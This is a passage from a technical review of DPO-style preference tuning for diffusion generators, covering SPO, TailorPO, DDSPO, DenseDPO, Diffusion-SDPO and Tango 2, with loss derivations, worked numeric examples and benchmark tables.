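| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 29.31 | 0.94 | 6.02 | 59.6 |
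| SPO | 23.06 | 31.80 | 1.08 | 6.36 | 55.2 |

PickScore is a weak test of SPO because SPO's judge began as a copy of it. But when ten people compared 300 pairs of images, they also preferred SPO's for visual appeal, choosing its image in 58% of cases and Diffusion-DPO's in 23%, with the rest drawn. On following the prompt, 42% of comparisons were draws.

SPO almost entirely stops training on layout rather than supplying better verdicts on it, and the GenEval column shows what this gives up. SPO compares images that already share a layout and skips the noisiest quarter of the process (noise levels above 750 out of 1,000). When Liang and colleagues included that quarter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the aesthetic score fell to 5.11, below the untuned model's 5.37, whereas normal SPO reached 5.89. They explain that very noisy images are hard to compare and barely contain detail.

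The problem may come more from the judge than from the steps. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the judge, because it already works on noisy images. With that judge, training can cover noise levels up to 950, and the paper reports that samples from high noise levels are crucial. DenseReward, an earlier method, kept the single verdict but gave the initial steps extra weight.

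Training SPO, including its preference model, took about 80 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 234 for SDXL, compared with 384 and 4,800 for Diffusion-DPO. For SDXL, one denoising step changed the image too little to give a clear winner, so each candidate ran for four steps before the comparison. SPO needs a sampler that adds random noise. The usual flow-matching samplers, such as those of Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, are deterministic, so with these all four candidates would be identical.

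### TailorPO: ranking by expected reward

TailorPO, the method of Ren and colleagues, also draws its candidates from a shared $x_t$, but it needs no special preference model. It estimates $Q$ by taking the clean image the network currently predicts from the noisy one and scoring it with an ordinary reward model.

This saves a training run, but it scores the average of the possible images instead of averaging their scores. At high noise levels that average is a blur, which ordinary reward models aren't trained to score. This may hurt the results. In the SPO experiments, when Liang and colleagues used plain PickScore as the judge instead of their own model, the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored below the untuned one on three of the four metrics.

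Ren and colleagues also found a problem with the direction of the gradient. Their example is D3PO, a relative of Diffusion-DPO that samples two complete paths, ranks the finished images and applies DPO to the model's actual steps. Each step is a Gaussian draw around a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$. If a change in the network's parameters moves the two means in about the same way, the update pushes them along

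$$\big(x^w_{t-1} - x^l_{t-1}\big) + \big(\mu_\theta(x^l_t) - \mu_\theta(x^w_t)\big)$$

The first bracket points from the loser to the winner, and the second points back towards the loser. For example, suppose a pixel has a mean of 5 and a draw of 5.1 on the winning path, and a mean of 1 and a draw of 1.3 on the losing path. The brackets are 5.1 − 1.3 = 3.8 and 1 − 5 = −4, so the update moves the pixel by −0.2, towards the loser.

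Ren and colleagues conclude that this greatly weakens DPO. They describe a shift towards the dispreferred sample, which is a little misleading because the problem is more heavy noise than a reversed signal. The brackets nearly cancel, and the remainder (0.1 − 0.3) is just the difference between the two random draws. Over many pairs, draws that helped an image win should still push the model weakly in the right direction, much as in policy-gradient training.

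Starting both candidates from the same $x_t$ removes the problem, because the two means are then identical and the second bracket is zero, so the update points straight from loser to winner. But candidates that differ by one step can be nearly the same, so a variant called TailorPO-G uses the reward model's gradient to nudge the winner towards a higher reward, which requires a differentiable reward model.

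Wu, Huang and colleagues compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*. With prompts about common animals, the aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.46 with D3PO, 6.66 with TailorPO and 6.96 with TailorPO-G. With the more varied prompts of Pick-a-Pic, it rose from 5.28 to 5.47 with D3PO, 5.44 with TailorPO and 5.58 with TailorPO-G, so plain TailorPO had no advantage over D3PO. The aesthetic score was also the training reward, so these figures are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

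The same paper argues that TailorPO's step reward is biased, because $Q$ reflects the whole path so far. It proposes ranking candidates by the change in $Q$ over the step instead. But two candidates from the same $x_t$ start with the same $Q$, so subtracting it from both can't change their order. The revised version did score higher (7.28 on the animal prompts), but this argument doesn't explain why.

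TailorPO and SPO also differ in which sample they continue from after each comparison. TailorPO uses the winner, while SPO picks one at random. In SPO's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, continuing from the winner instead cut the aesthetic score from 5.89 to 3.96, which Liang and colleagues attribute to reduced variety in the training paths. Nobody seems to have tested whether a random choice would improve TailorPO too.

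### DDSPO: degraded prompts instead of verdicts

The stepwise contrastive method of December 2025 uses no judge at all. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, call it DDSPO. They take a prompt $c$ and make a worse version $c^-$, for instance by deleting 40% to 70% of its words. The frozen reference model generates an image from each. At every noise level, its prediction under the full prompt is the target to match, and its prediction under the degraded prompt is the target to avoid. In the Diffusion-DPO loss, the margin becomes

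$$m = \big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t, c)\big\|^2 - \Big[\big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(x^l_t, c)\big\|^2 - \big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c^-) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The first term only keeps the model near the reference. The two models are identical when training starts, so this term has no gradient and the first update comes entirely from the loser term. That update moves the prediction along $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c^-)$, which is the direction of classifier-free guidance with a degraded prompt in place of a blank one. DDSPO may therefore work partly by building stronger guidance into the model. Comparing it with the untuned model at several guidance scales would help to test this.

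The method needs only prompts (200,000 from DiffusionDB, a public collection) and the images generated from them, with no human labels or reward model. The rejected images are optional, since a version that reused unrelated good images in their place kept most of the gain.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDSPO raised the GenEval score from 0.425 to 0.505, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.484 on the same generated pairs. Because the data was the same, this is fairly good evidence that the step-level targets help. Both methods made the outputs less like real photographs, raising FID from 13.1 to 16.4 with DDSPO and to 18.0 with Diffusion-DPO. Unlike SPO, DDSPO also works on flow-matching models, and it raised the GenEval score of one, SANA, from 0.681 to 0.727.

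For aesthetics, Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to make the pictures uglier. DDSPO then raised SDXL's HPSv2 score from 27.89 to 28.78, slightly above Diffusion-DPO's 28.55 but below SPO's 29.21, which is a good result for a method that uses no labels. But Kim and colleagues assume that the full prompt gives the better prediction at every noise level, so they still apply one verdict to all the steps, though a more plausible one, instead of judging each step separately. Since the reference model supplies both targets, the method can't learn a preference that the reference and the prompts don't already contain.

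### Video pairs that reward stillness

A verdict on a whole video covers every moment of the clip as well as every noise level. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, found that preferences between ordinary video pairs are also biased towards clips with little motion. Current generators make clean slow-motion clips, but their clips with more motion often have flickering or distorted limbs. If two clips for a prompt start from independent noise, one may be clean but almost still, while the other moves as requested but has visible faults. Annotators tend to choose the still one, and collecting more labels of this kind can't correct the bias because the new labels will have it too.

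Ordinary DPO on about 10,000 such pairs improved most qualities of the model's videos but reduced their motion. On MotionBench, a set of 419 prompts about human action, the score for dynamic motion from VBench, a standard suite of video metrics, fell from 83.7 to 72.6.

Automatic judges can have the same bias. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame. VisionReward, a reward model fitted to overall human preferences, scored the frozen copy higher than the original for about 70% of the clips. VideoReward, which averages separate scores for different qualities, did so for fewer than 21%.

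Their first repair changes how the pairs are made. They take a real video $x$ that matches the prompt, add two different noise patterns to it, and let the model denoise both versions:

$$x^a_\eta = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^a, \qquad x^b_\eta = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^b$$

At $\eta = 0.75$ the sampler skips the first quarter of its steps, which normally determine the overall motion. Both clips therefore follow the real video's movement and differ only in local detail, so annotators can no longer pick the one that moves less. The two clips in a pair share the same $\eta$, drawn between 0.65 and 0.8. When they had different values, the DPO loss fell quickly but the videos didn't improve, probably because the model learned to recognise the amount of added noise.

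### Labels for each second

The second repair is to label each one-second segment separately. This is possible because the two clips show the same action at the same moment. More than 60% of the pairs turned out to have segments won by each side, so a single verdict would have rewarded some faulty footage. Let $\ell_f$ be +1 if clip $a$ wins segment $f$, −1 if clip $b$ wins and 0 for a tie, and let $s_f$ be the tuned model's denoising loss on that segment minus the reference model's. The DenseDPO loss is

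$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(-\beta \sum_f \ell_f\,\big[s_f(x^a) - s_f(x^b)\big]\right)$$

Tied segments contribute nothing. The paper's pseudo-code differs slightly from this formula because it applies the sigmoid to each frame before averaging. Under the formula, a large margin on one segment can make up for a poor one elsewhere, whereas the code trains on every frame that has a winner.

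The table shows VisionReward's separate scores on 128 prompts with difficult motion. "Aligned pairs" means pairs built from a real video but labelled with one verdict per clip.

| Tuning | Prompt match | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| DPO on aligned pairs | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
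| DenseDPO | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

The aligned pairs restore most of the motion but lose some quality, and the segment labels recover both. In a user study on the same prompts, people found DenseDPO's clips more dynamic than ordinary DPO's and about equal in other respects. To check whether annotators had just been more careful with short segments, Wu and colleagues merged the segment labels into one majority verdict per clip. The results dropped to the level of the third row, so the gain comes from training on separate segments.

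DenseDPO needs real videos with matching prompts, which ordinary DPO doesn't. It used 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, but these took about as much time to annotate. A general vision-language model can do the annotation instead. OpenAI's o3 matched the human verdict on 53% of five-second clips, hardly better than chance, but on 70% of one-second segments. Training on o3's segment labels gave scores of 0.368 for visual quality and 0.672 for motion, close to the results with human labels, but used 5.5 times as many videos.

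### Damage outside the blurred patch

Aligned pairs gave weaker results, even though two clips that differ only in their faults should be ideal for DPO. The winner's and loser's terms should cancel where the clips are identical. Wu and colleagues suspected that these terms don't cancel, because a fault in one place makes the network predict worse everywhere else too.

They tested this on Flux, an openly released image generator, with 5,195 real photographs. They blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each compressed image, at four strengths, and treated the original as the winner and the blurred version as the loser. Both received the same noise, so the two images and the correct predictions were identical outside the patch. Even so, the denoising loss outside the patch was higher for the blurred version, and the gap grew with the strength of the blur.

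Suppose the correct value is 1.00 at a point where neither image has a fault, and the network predicts 1.30 for the winner and 1.32 for the loser. Lowering the winner's loss pulls the prediction down with a force proportional to 0.30, and raising the loser's loss pushes it up with a force proportional to 0.32. If both predictions respond to training in the same way, the net effect is to move them up, away from the correct value. Diffusion-DPO's published code makes this worse by using the same noise pattern for the winner and the loser, because the loser's term then dominates at each training step and not just on average.

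The experiment measured losses in an untuned model, so it shows the imbalance, but the resulting damage is only a prediction. Wu and colleagues saw oversaturated frames after DPO on aligned pairs, which fits that prediction. DenseDPO avoids the problem only in tied segments, which contribute no loss. In a segment with a winner, a distorted hand still counts against the whole frame, including the background that is correct in both clips.

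## When pushing away the loser damages the winner

Both images of a preference pair go through the same network, so an update that worsens the model's denoising of the loser can also worsen its denoising of the winner. The blurred-patch test by DenseDPO's developers showed how this could start inside a single image. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed it over whole training runs in *Diffusion-SDPO*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and tracked the denoising losses of the winners and losers relative to the reference model. The margin between the two widened as intended, but both losses rose, which meant the tuned model had become worse than the reference at denoising even the images people preferred.

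### Why both losses can rise

Diffusion-DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so adding the same amount to the winner's and the loser's denoising losses leaves it unchanged. A model that gets slightly worse on the winner and much worse on the loser can therefore have the same DPO loss as one that has improved on the winner.

It is also easier for the model to get worse on both images than to improve on the winner. The reference model has already been trained for a long time on the denoising loss, and much of its remaining error is unavoidable because many clean images fit the same noisy one, so there is little room to improve. Almost any disturbance of the weights raises the loser's loss, and it often raises the winner's too because both depend on the same weights.

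### How much weight the loser can have

Fu and colleagues ask how strongly a training step can push away the loser without raising the winner's loss. Let $L^w$ and $L^l$ be half the difference between the tuned and the reference model's denoising losses on the winner and the loser. Diffusion-DPO's gradient is a positive factor times $\nabla L^w - \nabla L^l$, and the factor changes only the length of the step. Now give the loser an adjustable weight $\lambda$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

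$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big(\nabla L^w - \lambda\,\nabla L^l\big)$$

For a small step, the change in the winner's loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta L^w \approx -\eta\,\big(\|\nabla L^w\|^2 - \lambda\,\nabla L^w \cdot \nabla L^l\big)$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is zero or negative, the winner's loss doesn't rise at any weight. If it is positive, pushing the loser's loss up also pushes the winner's up, and the winner is safe only if

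$$\lambda \le \frac{\|\nabla L^w\|^2}{\nabla L^w \cdot \nabla L^l}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with a winner gradient of (1, 0) and a loser gradient of (2, 1). The squared length of the winner gradient is 1 and its dot product with the loser gradient is 2, so the largest safe weight is 1/2 = 0.5. The table gives the changes in units of $\eta$.

| Weight on the loser | Winner's loss | Loser's loss | Margin |
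|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | +3 | −2 |

At weight 1, which is ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the winner's loss rises the most. This row also has the largest improvement in the margin, so the DPO loss falls fastest there. Below a weight of one third, the margin moves in the wrong direction, because lowering the winner's loss lowers the loser's even more. The condition therefore keeps the winner's loss from rising but doesn't ensure that the model learns the preference.

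### From parameter gradients to prediction errors

Computing this bound exactly requires two full gradients for every pair, each with hundreds of millions of entries or more. Fu and colleagues replace them with gradients with respect to the network's output. For a squared error these are simply the prediction errors, $g^w = \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t, t, c) - \epsilon$ and likewise $g^l$, which training computes anyway. The chain rule gives $\nabla L^w = J_w^\top g^w$, where the Jacobian $J_w$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. The bound becomes

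$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}\;\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{(g^w)^\top J_w J_w^\top g^w}{\|g^w\|^2} \bigg/ \frac{(g^w)^\top J_w J_l^\top g^l}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

The factor $\rho$ is as expensive as the original gradients, so they replace it with a constant, $1 - \mu$. The slack $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value weakens the push against the loser:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

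The method, called Diffusion-SDPO (the S stands for "safeguarded"), limits this weight to between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 if the dot product is zero or negative. It multiplies only the loser's gradient by the weight and leaves the value of the loser's loss unchanged, so the sigmoid still uses the true margin.

Suppose the predictions at some point are too high by 0.30 on the winner and 0.32 on the loser. Without slack, the weight is $0.30^2/(0.30 \times 0.32) = 0.94$, which makes the two forces equal. The slack makes the winner's force larger. It also leaves a margin for curvature, which the small-step approximation ignores. In the row for weight 0.5 above, for example, the winner's loss is flat to first order, but a finite step could still raise it.

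On one A100 graphics card, a training step took 184 seconds with the safeguard and 183 without it. Using exact parameter gradients increased the time to 314 seconds and gave almost the same scores. A constant weight gave roughly two thirds of the improvement in PickScore and HPSv2. Much of the benefit therefore comes from pushing less hard against losers in general, and the rest from adapting the weight to each pair.

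The abstract's claim that the winner's error is guaranteed not to increase "at each optimization step" is too strong for the method as Fu and colleagues run it. The guarantee needs exact gradients and very small steps. With a fixed slack, $1-\mu$ can exceed the true $\rho$ for some pairs, and two outputs with opposing errors get full weight even if their parameter gradients conflict. Each update also averages over 2,048 pairs, and the formula doesn't prevent pushing away one pair's loser from increasing the error on another pair's winner. In the reported training curves, however, the winners' average loss drops early and stays low.

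### Results on Stable Diffusion, SDXL and Ovis-U1

Fu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 (slack 0.9) and SDXL (slack 0.6) on Pick-a-Pic for 2,000 steps. The table shows average scores on the HPSv2 test prompts.

| Model and tuning | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, untuned | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | 0.348 | −0.05 |
| SD 1.5, winners only | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.359 | 0.66 |
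| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.355 | 0.17 |
| SD 1.5, with safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 5.87 | 0.360 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, untuned | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 6.13 | 0.385 | 0.90 |
| SDXL, winners only | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 5.97 | 0.381 | 0.85 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 6.14 | 0.384 | 1.02 |
| SDXL, with safeguard | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 6.13 | 0.388 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the safeguard clearly improves Diffusion-DPO, producing the better image on 68% of prompts, averaged over the five scorers. But fine-tuning on the winners alone does about as well. Across three sets of prompts and five scorers, the safeguarded version is ahead in 9 of 15 comparisons. With a slack of 0.9, it may behave much like winners-only training.

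The SDXL results are better evidence that the losers still contribute. Winners-only training lowers all five of SDXL's scores, while safeguarded DPO raises four and leaves the fifth almost unchanged. However, safeguarded DPO improves only slightly on plain Diffusion-DPO, with an average win rate of 55%. The contrast between the two models also supports the earlier explanation that Stable Diffusion 1.5 has more to gain than SDXL from imitating the winners, because here both models share the same dataset and metrics.

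The safeguard also works with other losses. Adding it to DMPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raises ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.71, and the combination beats winners-only training on all five scorers. It adds little to DSPO, a variant that already gives the winner more weight as training proceeds.

The safeguard can help even where plain DPO does no visible harm, as it did with Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. Plain DPO on about 33,000 pairs barely changed the model's scores, with HPSv2 moving from 0.2986 to 0.2997 and DPG-Bench, which tests long prompts, from 83.72 to 83.78. With the safeguard, these scores reached 0.3082 and 84.84. The safeguard also raised the score on GEdit-EN, an image-editing benchmark, from 6.42 to 6.60, compared with 6.43 under plain DPO.

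### Longer training and collapse

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 is trained for longer with Diffusion-DPO, its PickScore and HPSv2 rise early, then level off or fall. Its pictures become oversaturated and develop texture artefacts, and some become distorted. With the safeguard, the scores rise for longer and settle at a higher level, and the pictures stay clean.

This differs from ordinary over-optimisation because PickScore itself falls, even though it was trained on the same human choices as the diffusion model. Damage to the denoiser is the more likely cause, so better labels might not prevent the fall. A developer can watch for the problem by logging the winner's loss separately from the margin. Fu and colleagues advise raising the slack if the winner's loss drifts upwards and lowering it if the margin stops improving.

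Their most dramatic failure involves FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, which they tuned on 186,000 pairs of their own.

| Tuning of FLUX.1-dev | ImageReward | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.66 | 85.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO | −0.78 | 0.23 | 58.97 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 1% of the learning rate | 0.99 | 0.66 | 85.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 1.11 | 0.71 | 86.36 |

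Plain Diffusion-DPO ruined the model at the normal learning rate and had no effect at a hundredth of it. The safeguarded version improved all the scores at the normal rate. Plain DPO might also have worked at a learning rate between these two. The table omits winners-only training, which would be the most useful comparison.

The settings also suggest that the protection on this model came mainly from the slack, a hand-chosen constant. Fu and colleagues used $\mu = 0.99$ and typically got a weight of about 0.1, so the ratio of errors before the slack must have been about 10. Without the slack, the method would have capped that ratio at 1, which gives plain Diffusion-DPO.

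### Shrinking and growing gradients

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, attribute the instability to the size of the gradients rather than their direction. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so the winner's gradient shrinks as the model approaches the winner's target, while the loser's gradient grows as the model moves away from the loser's target. The push away from the loser therefore comes to outweigh the pull toward the winner.

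They observed this in a method for generating paintings. A first model learns from pictures whose prompts list their good and bad attributes, such as a clear focal point or blurred edges. It then makes two predictions for the same noisy painting, $z^w$ steered towards the good attributes and $z^l$ towards the bad ones. The final model is trained with a Diffusion-DPO loss in which these predictions replace the true noise.

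Suppose the model predicts a single number, currently 0.5, and the winner's target is 0 and the loser's is 1. The pull towards 0 and the push away from 1 both have strength 1, and both lower the prediction. When it reaches 0, the pull is gone but the push has grown to 2, so the prediction overshoots. At −1, the push of 4 away from the loser outweighs the pull of 2 back towards the winner. The net downward force is 2 at every point. The sigmoid weakens this force as the margin widens, but never to zero, so the winner's error first falls and then rises.

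Meng and colleagues keep the direction of the push and give it the same strength as the pull. To do this, they replace the loser's term with an ordinary squared error to a new target on the far side of the prediction:

$$z^{\text{new}} = \epsilon_\theta + \frac{\epsilon_\theta - z^l}{\|\epsilon_\theta - z^l\|}\;\|\epsilon_\theta - z^w\|$$

Training treats this target as fixed during each step. In the example, the pull and the push now both vanish at 0, so the prediction stops at the winner's target.

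The table compares versions of SDXL with and without the stabilised loss. The negative attributes are an automatic annotator's count of flaws per picture.

| Method | Negative attributes | FID | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.79 | 93.12 | 0.2080 | 0.2906 | 0.919 |
| Attribute method | 5.21 | 88.07 | 0.2088 | 0.2918 | 0.926 |
| Attribute method, stabilised | 5.18 | 87.37 | 0.2083 | 0.3039 | 0.931 |

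Most of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO comes from the attribute method. Stabilising the loss adds little except on HPSv2, and even that gain is doubtful because it depends on the guidance strength used to build the two targets. The stabilised version scored 0.3039 at a strength of 2, but 0.2837 at 1.5 and 0.2865 at 2.5, both below the unstabilised version's 0.2918. The training curves are better evidence for stabilisation, as the winner's and loser's losses swing widely without it and decline smoothly with it. Meng and colleagues also say that it makes training more than ten times faster.

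They believe the imbalance affects all methods based on Diffusion-DPO, but it probably matters less for ordinary pairs, at least early on. The gradient with respect to the prediction grows with the square root of the loss, so a rise in the loser's loss from 0.1000 to 0.1030 makes its gradient only 1.5% larger. In Fu and colleagues' curves, the winner's loss also rises, so its gradient grows too. The overlap between the two gradients better explains how the damage starts. Their unequal sizes could speed it up once the losses have moved a long way.

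Under both remedies, the two losses still move together, but they now fall instead of rising. Meng and colleagues admit that their method doesn't reach the ideal, in which the model gets better at the winners and worse at the losers.

### Caps and penalties

Other developers limit one of the two terms. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Diffusion-DPO as a baseline for tuning robot controllers built on diffusion models, and found it unstable because training could improve the objective by making the losers worse. They stopped counting any rise in the loser's loss beyond 0.02 and penalised further increases. Training became much more stable, but they also clipped the gradients and averaged the weights over time, so the effect of the cap alone is unknown. They also replaced the reference model with the latest controller in every round, so the cap limits the damage in each round but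 not the total.

A penalty can instead apply only when the model denoises the winner worse than the reference does. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, add such a term, $\lambda \max(0,\, \ell_\theta(x^w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^w))$, to the margin when tuning a video model with real clips as winners and the model's own reconstructions of them as losers. The idea comes from DPOP, a language-model method. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, their version of DPOP reached an ImageReward of 0.37, above Diffusion-DPO's 0.17 but well below the safeguard's 0.62. Winner and loser losses also rose together in the text-to-audio model TangoFlux, and its developers added the winner's own denoising loss to the objective.

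### Wrong labels and flawed winners

All of these remedies assume that the label is correct, so if an annotator marked the worse image as the winner, they protect the worse image. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) simulates noisy preferences by flipping 10% of the labels, which it describes as roughly the rate at which people disagree about images. In Pick-a-Pic, 10% would be about 85,000 pairs.

Lowering the loser's weight protects the winner, but it also makes the information in the losers more vulnerable to labelling errors. Suppose that 10% of the labels are swapped and the loser's weight is 0.1, and ignore the sigmoid factor. The worse image of a pair is then labelled the winner 10% of the time, which pulls the model towards it with an average strength of 0.10. It is labelled the loser 90% of the time, which pushes the model away with an average strength of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two almost cancel,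 so the model learns practically nothing about what to avoid. In plain Diffusion-DPO, where the loser's weight is 1, the net push away from the worse image would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Some methods focus on the preference labels. *DeDPO* (2026) statistically corrects the preference loss for unreliable machine-made labels, and *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) adapts DPO to minority preferences in the data. A developer could combine either approach with a limit on the loser's gradient.

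Even a correct label means only that one image is better than the other. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows winners from Pick-a-Pic with visible artefacts and unnatural colours. A model that denoises these images well also learns their flaws. Chen, Deng and colleagues instead use professional photographs as winners. To make the losers, they have an older inpainting model redraw the most eye-catching part of each photograph, usually badly. They first train the diffusion model to favour the photographs over its own images, then apply Diffusion-DPO to the constructed pairs. With only 512 pairs, the results were competitive with methods trained on human preferences.

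However, a photograph and its partly redrawn copy are nearly identical, so their gradients overlap strongly. *Di3PO* (2026) argues that this similarity helps, because the shared content cancels and the training signal concentrates on the part that differs. This is largely compatible with the safe-weight analysis. If the loser's gradient on the shared content is 1.05 times the winner's, 95% of the push exactly cancels the pull, but the remaining 5% still makes the winner worse. A weight of 0.95 would remove that remainder and keep nearly all of the contrast in the redrawn part, whereas a slack of 0.9 would discard most of that contrast. For pairs this similar, a slack close to zero is probably the better starting point.

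## Tango 2: DPO for text-to-audio generation

Diffusion-DPO also works on sound. In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) used it to tune Tango, an openly released model that turns a written description into a short audio clip. They built their preference pairs without human judges and describe this as the first attempt to improve text-to-audio generation through preference optimisation. Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) had tuned the same model using human feedback two months earlier, in *BATON*, so the claim is true only of training on preference pairs.

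Tango works much like Stable Diffusion. A language model, FLAN-T5-Large, encodes the description, and a diffusion model generates a compressed spectrogram, a chart of each frequency's strength over time. A decoder expands the spectrogram, and another network turns it into a waveform. Because the diffusion model predicts noise, as Stable Diffusion does, the Diffusion-DPO loss applies without changes. Most of the new work in Tango 2 was on the data.

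### Fifteen thousand pairs without human judges

The dataset, Audio-alpaca, contains 15,025 preference pairs. Tango generated all the clips, and the captions come from the training set of AudioCaps, a collection of captioned real-world recordings. Majumder and colleagues made the losing clips in three ways.

In its simplest method for building preference pairs, Tango 2 sampled repeatedly from the same caption. It grouped the AudioCaps captions by meaning into 200 clusters, took 70 captions from each, and generated two sets of four clips for every caption selected. One set used 5, 25, 50 and 100 denoising steps, so some of its clips should be noisy. The other used 50 steps for all four clips. In each set, the clip with the highest CLAP score became the winner and the other three became losers.

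Another way was to generate the loser from a caption with wrong content. GPT-4 rewrote each caption five times, keeping some of its concepts and changing others. For example, "People cheering and race cars racing by" became "Crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past". Tango then generated one clip from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Both entered the dataset under the original caption, the first as the winner and the second as the loser.

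The third way used the same procedure on captions containing "while", "before", "after", "then" or "followed", but with instructions for GPT-4 to change the order of the events. GPT-4's first rewrite of "A man is speaking then a sewing machine briefly turns on and off" was "A sewing machine briefly starts, then a man begins speaking", so the loser should contain the right sounds in the wrong order.

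Every pair then had to pass a filter based on two versions of CLAP:

| Condition | First CLAP model | Second CLAP model |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | at least 0.45 | at least 0.60 |
| Loser's score | at least 0.40 | at least 0 |
| Winner's lead | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

Suppose the first model scores the two sewing-machine clips 0.62 and 0.47, and the second scores them 0.66 and 0.50. The pair meets all the conditions and enters the dataset. If the loser had scored 0.60 on the first model, the lead would have been only 0.02 and the pair would have failed. If Majumder and colleagues generated every planned clip, repeated sampling alone produced 84,000 candidate pairs, and only about 7% of them passed.

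| How the loser was made | Pairs | Winner's average CLAP score | Loser's average CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same caption, different numbers of steps | 3,004 | 0.645 | 0.447 |
| Same caption, same number of steps | 2,725 | 0.647 | 0.494 |
| Caption with wrong content | 4,544 | 0.641 | 0.425 |
| Caption with events reordered | 4,752 | 0.649 | 0.458 |

### Do the reordered pairs teach order?

Only two of GPT-4's five rewrites of the sewing-machine caption reverse the events. Two others change a sound, for instance by replacing the sewing machine with a blender. The fifth, "The sound of a sewing machine is heard after a man's voice", keeps the original order, so a clip that follows it is no worse a match for the original caption.

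Tango also introduces errors because it often fails to follow the order of events in a caption. If it followed the order 70% of the time and reversed it otherwise, both clips would come out as intended in 49% of pairs. In 9%, both would be reversed, making the labelled loser the better clip. In the other 42%, the two clips would have the same order, so the pair would provide no training signal about order.

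The CLAP filter is poorly suited to removing such pairs. *CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) tested CLAP-type models on recordings that contain the same events in different orders, and the models matched captions to recordings only marginally better than chance. *T-CLAP* (2024) attributes this to encoders that are insensitive to temporal information.

The filter may remove the most useful pairs. A loser with the same sounds as the winner in reverse order would get nearly the same CLAP score, so the pair would fall short of the minimum lead. The reordered pairs that passed have an average lead of 0.19, compared with 0.15 for clips made from the same caption with the same number of steps. The clips in these reordered pairs probably differ in more than order. For example, the loser may lack one of the sounds.

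### Training and results

Training began with one epoch (one pass through the dataset) of ordinary fine-tuning on the winners, followed by four epochs of DPO with $\beta = 2000$ and a learning rate of $9.6 \times 10^{-7}$. At 32 pairs per update, the DPO stage took about 1,900 updates. The whole run took about 3.5 hours on two A100 graphics cards.

The first epoch resembles a round of RAFT, since the winners are Tango's own clips with high CLAP scores. Majumder and colleagues report no results for a model that stopped after that epoch, so their comparison with Tango doesn't show how much the rejected clips contributed. This gap is serious because training only on winners worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

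The table below gives results on the AudioCaps test set. The inception score is high when an audio classifier assigns each clip a label with high probability and the clips together cover many kinds of sound. The KL divergence compares the classifier's labels for a generated clip with its labels for the real recording. Lower values are better for KL divergence and Fréchet audio distance (FAD). People rated the clips from 1 to 5 for sound quality and relevance to the caption.

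| Model | CLAP | Inception score | KL | FAD | Quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 (large) | 0.44 | 8.29 | 1.54 | 2.11 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Tango | 0.54 | 7.87 | 1.15 | 2.51 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
| Tango 2 | 0.57 | 9.09 | 1.12 | 2.69 | 3.99 | 4.07 |

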